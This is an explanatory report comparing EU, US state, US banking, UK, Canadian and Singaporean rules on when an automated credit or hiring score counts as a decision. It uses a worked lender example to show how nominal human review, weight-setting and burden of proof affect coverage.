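SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

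Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A credit bureau whose scores are used this way needs one of three justifications: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

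The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't. But as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out, the ruling depended on a factual finding about how lenders behave. A bureau whose customers often lend to people with low scores might fall outside it.

The German court's finding is a kind of agreement rate, so like any agreement rate it doesn't measure how many decisions the score changed. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 applicants in the fictional example lender's before-and-after test scored below 620, and that underwriters refused 240 of them before seeing the score and 380 (95%) after seeing it. The 95% refusal rate fits "almost all cases", but the score changed only 140 of the 400 decisions.

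Whether New York City's law applies to a hiring tool depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion, and requires a bias audit before an employer uses one. The city's later rules narrowed that phrase. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, they cover an employer that relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

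An employer can fall outside this rule even when an automated tool largely determines its decisions. Suppose the example lender ranks candidates for an underwriting job by giving 45% of the weight to an automated test and 55% to an interview. The rule probably doesn't apply, because the test doesn't outweigh the interview. But if interviewers give almost everyone 7 or 8 out of 10 while test scores range widely, the test will largely determine who gets the job. If the standard deviation is 2 points for test scores and 0.5 for interview scores, and the two are uncorrelated, the test accounts for about 91% of the variation in total scores.

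Before the rules were final, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on NYC AEDT Proposed Rules* (2022) objected that the draft was narrower than the law the council had passed, and Data & Society (2023), a research institute, warned that such details would "dramatically blunt" the law.

### How a nominal reviewer can keep a company outside a rule

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business without such a reviewer has to tell people about the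 technology before using it on them, let them opt out (with some exceptions) and explain its use on request. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes human involvement as a way to avoid "burdensome compliance activities". That involvement can cost little. Suppose the example lender decided all 40 of its daily applications by score alone, then hired someone at $30 an hour to glance at each result for 30 seconds and confirm it. The score would still decide every case, and the checks would take 20 minutes a day, or about 83 hours a year, at a cost of roughly $2,500.

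People who commented on the regulations made this objection, and some said businesses already used minimal human involvement to escape New York City's law. In *FSOR Appendix B*, the California Privacy Protection Agency replied that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage", and that analysing an output includes spending the time and resources needed to do it. On that reading, the 30-second reviewer doesn't count. But this is hard to prove, because an inspector would need records of how long reviews took and how often they changed anything, and a company that wants to stay outside the rule has little reason to keep them.

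The lender's real underwriters would probably pass California's test because they understand the score, read other information and can overrule it. When they disagree with the model, they switch to its answer 81% of the time, but that rate isn't part of the test, which covers what reviewers know and do.

The California rules may not apply to the lender's loans. Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations* notes that the rules exclude personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial companies' customer data. The rules could still apply when the lender hires staff.

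### Colorado's lower threshold

Colorado's new law, signed in May 2026, has no such gap for lenders. It dropped earlier exemptions for banks and credit unions, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

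The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a model that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, such as whether to give them a loan, a job or insurance. The model's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in it. This threshold is much lower than California's. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked Colorado to raise it, arguing that vague terms could discourage innovation and leave companies with conflicting duties in different states.

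In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two ways to test whether a score had material influence on a decision. Both would presume that it did if the decision-maker saw the score before or while deciding and the outcome matched it. The company would then have to produce evidence to the contrary.

Under the stricter draft, that evidence could be a judgment the decision-maker recorded before seeing the score. The example lender already keeps such records. They would support its case for the 240 low-scoring applicants whom underwriters initially refused, but weaken it for the 140 whom underwriters initially approved. But sorting refusals this way is hardly worth the trouble. The lender could simply send the required notice to everyone it refuses, especially since the law lets a creditor add the information to the notice it already sends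 under federal law.

Under the looser draft, a company could instead show that a qualified person with authority to decide had reviewed substantial other information, and that the outcome was consistent with it. The lender's underwriters could say this about most files, including many of the 140 they changed. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, also expects companies to avoid the looser draft more easily. The stricter draft provides better evidence of influence because it relies on before-and-after records, although careless first answers would make those records less reliable.

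The table shows how each test would probably treat the lender's loan decisions if it applied to them, ignoring exemptions.

| Test | Underwriters who read the file and see the score | A reviewer who confirms the score in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| EU ruling on SCHUFA | Covered, if a low score nearly always means refusal | Covered |
| New York City | Unclear, because underwriters use no fixed weights | Covered, unless the company can show that other criteria counted as much |
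| California | Not covered | Covered, if the regulator can prove there was no real analysis |
| Colorado, stricter draft | Covered when the outcome matches the score, unless the company has contrary evidence | Covered |
| Colorado, looser draft | Often not covered | Covered |

The burden of proof matters as much as a rule's wording. A nominal reviewer is more useful to a company if the regulator has to show that the review had no substance than if the company has to show that it was genuine.

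If Colorado's law covers a refusal, the company must describe the model's role within 30 days. The draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) would also require the company to disclose the applicant's score if it was a principal reason for the refusal. Applicants can correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a trained person who "does not default to the system output". They have no right to have the score itself corrected. If a credit bureau's coding error turned accurate data into a wrong score, as happened at Equifax, an applicant would have to rely on the human review.

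The law also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise information for human review. It would therefore probably not cover the example lender's file summaries, even if they left out a fact that would have changed the decision.

Only the state attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law. Companies get 60 days to fix a violation, unless it was knowing or repeated, but this option expires in 2030 (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new law dropped the old one's requirements to assess a system's impact and keep a risk management policy.

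### American guidance for banks

Bank regulators care more about whether a bank understands a model than about whether the model counts as the decision-maker. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) asks banks to concentrate on their most material models. A model's materiality depends on its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to business decisions, and its purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement.

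A bank can measure a model's exposure by the size of the portfolio the model affects. This measure is similar to the "at stake" column in the example lender's inventory, where loan approvals came to $20 million a year. The guidance doesn't call for measuring what share of those decisions the model changes, so a score that underwriters ignore could have the same exposure as one they always follow.

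The agencies also want banks to consider their models together, including any reliance on common assumptions, methods or data, such as one bureau's files.

*Effective challenge* is the guidance's term for critical review by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. Standing matters because managers can otherwise ignore the reviewers, which is a common weakness. Banks should normally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need prevents this, they should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

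These principles also apply to models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier won't reveal its code or data. The bank should learn how the model works, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep checking that it still suits the bank's business. Monitoring may show that a model needs adjusting or rebuilding.

SR 11-7 called for banks to keep contingency plans in case a supplier withdrew its model. The new text, which is the document model specialists use most, leaves this out. Separate American guidance from 2023 does cover ending relationships with suppliers in general.

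SR 26-2 is limited in three ways. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots, and AI agents, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should still choose suitable controls for them, but the guidance doesn't describe any. It also sets no enforceable standards, so supervisors won't criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe.

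OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It also said bank regulators planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other countries' rules cover a wider range of systems. The UK's statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks allowed to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a system that produces text can still count as a model. Banks must rank their models by materiality and complexity, make a named senior manager responsible and have models independently validated. The statement also treats restricting a model's use as a normal way to deal with its weaknesses.

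Canada's Guideline E-23, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks and expressly includes AI. It treats decommissioning as a stage in a model's life, alongside development, review, deployment and monitoring. This makes it more useful than SR 26-2 to a company planning to replace a model.

Singapore's proposed guidelines come closest to addressing influence. The Monetary Authority of Singapore released them for consultation in November 2025. They would apply to all the financial institutions it regulates and cover generative AI and agents. An institution would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the institution's *reliance* on it. A bank could use a switch fraction as evidence of reliance, although the proposal doesn't prescribe that or any other formula.

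All three are supervisory guidance rather than legislation, but supervisors expect institutions to follow them. The American agencies, by contrast, have announced that they won't criticise a bank merely for not following SR 26-2.

### Supplier concentration and exit in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding law for banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies since January 2025. It deals with operational dependence but contains no test of whether a supplier's output is right or how many decisions that output changes.

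Article 29 requires a financial company to consider concentration before it signs a contract for a technology service that supports a critical or important function. The company must ask whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on the same supplier, or a closely connected one, for other services. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives and consider the risks from long chains of subcontractors. It may still choose a single supplier, because the law sets no limit on concentration.

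Article 28 requires an exit strategy for these services. The company must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. Contracts must also provide for a transition period during which the old supplier continues the service, though this would have helped little in the June 2026 suspension.

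DORA's definition of a technology service includes digital and data services delivered through computer systems on an ongoing basis. This appears to cover many data feeds, as well as language models that a bank reaches over the internet. If a bank buys an AI tool from a vendor and the tool sends requests to another company's model, the model's developer is part of the subcontracting chain. An open-weight model that the bank runs itself has no continuing supplier, so these articles mostly don't apply. The bank must still manage the model under DORA's rules for the bank's own systems.

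Direct supervision of AI developers is more limited. DORA lets European authorities oversee suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist developer of language models such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, those authorities therefore oversee the host but not the developer. That may be enough for an outage at the host, but it would not help much if the developer changed or withdrew the model.

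### The ability to stop a system under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. High-risk uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and pricing life or health insurance. Depending on the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and safely halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

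Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 doesn't set a time limit for stopping a system or require a company to find stored outputs. If the example lender operated in the EU, it could stop the model and still have 1,200 faulty scores in its files.

Under Article 6 of the Act, a listed system may fall outside the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, as the lender's credit score does, so adding a nominal reviewer would not take the score out of that category. The summaries are harder to classify, because preparing a file seems preparatory but evaluating a person's finances may be profiling.

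These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready.

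### Flexible guidance or firm rules?

The American banking agencies argue that a practice that works at one bank may fail at another that faces different risks or uses the same model for a different purpose. They also point to fifteen years of experience and industry feedback since SR 11-7. California's regulator used similar reasoning when it refused to define human involvement more tightly, saying its rule has to work in many industries and situations.

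This is a good argument about validation methods. A bank can check a fraud model against confirmed frauds within weeks, while a mortgage model may take years to prove wrong, so a single procedure would suit neither. The argument is less convincing as a reason to leave out generative AI. If these systems change quickly, detailed instructions will become outdated, but a general expectation of independent testing would still apply.

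Critics of flexible rules have a stronger case on who is covered. Some commenters on California's regulations wanted reviewers to have guaranteed time and resources, and reasonable caseload limits. They argued that the mere presence of a reviewer proves little because of automation bias. That seems right, even though some reviewers, like the Allegheny County call workers, do catch errors.

A fixed limit on influence would be easy to evade. If a law covered any score with more than half the weight, companies would set the weight at 49%, much as the lender could set its hiring test at 45%. A firm duty to keep records would be harder to evade and would still let companies choose their methods. For example, a regulator could require lenders to record the underwriter's decision before and after the underwriter sees the score in a random 5% of cases, which is 500 files a year for the example lender.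 At an extra minute per file, this would take about eight hours a year, and an inspector could calculate the switch fraction directly from the records.

### What the rules require, by function

| Function | Main legal duties | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring influence | Colorado companies must work out whether a model materially influenced a decision | Any required measure, such as a flip rate |
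| Limiting influence | The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing | Any cap on one model's share of a company's decisions |
| Stopping | Trading firms need controls that block or cancel orders, and Article 14 will require a way to halt high-risk AI | Most other uses in the United States, where the AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill |
| Replacing | DORA requires exit plans, and EU benchmark users need fallback plans | Suppliers of less important services, and most companies outside finance |

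The table omits the American removal of credit ratings from federal rules, because companies remain free to use them.

The gaps are widest for small companies. Suppose the example lender is not a bank and has customers in Colorado. From January 2027 it would have to tell applicants about its score, explain the score's role in a refusal and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. None of the rules described here would require it to calculate a flip rate, cap the score's influence, build a way to switch the score off or arrange a second bureau.
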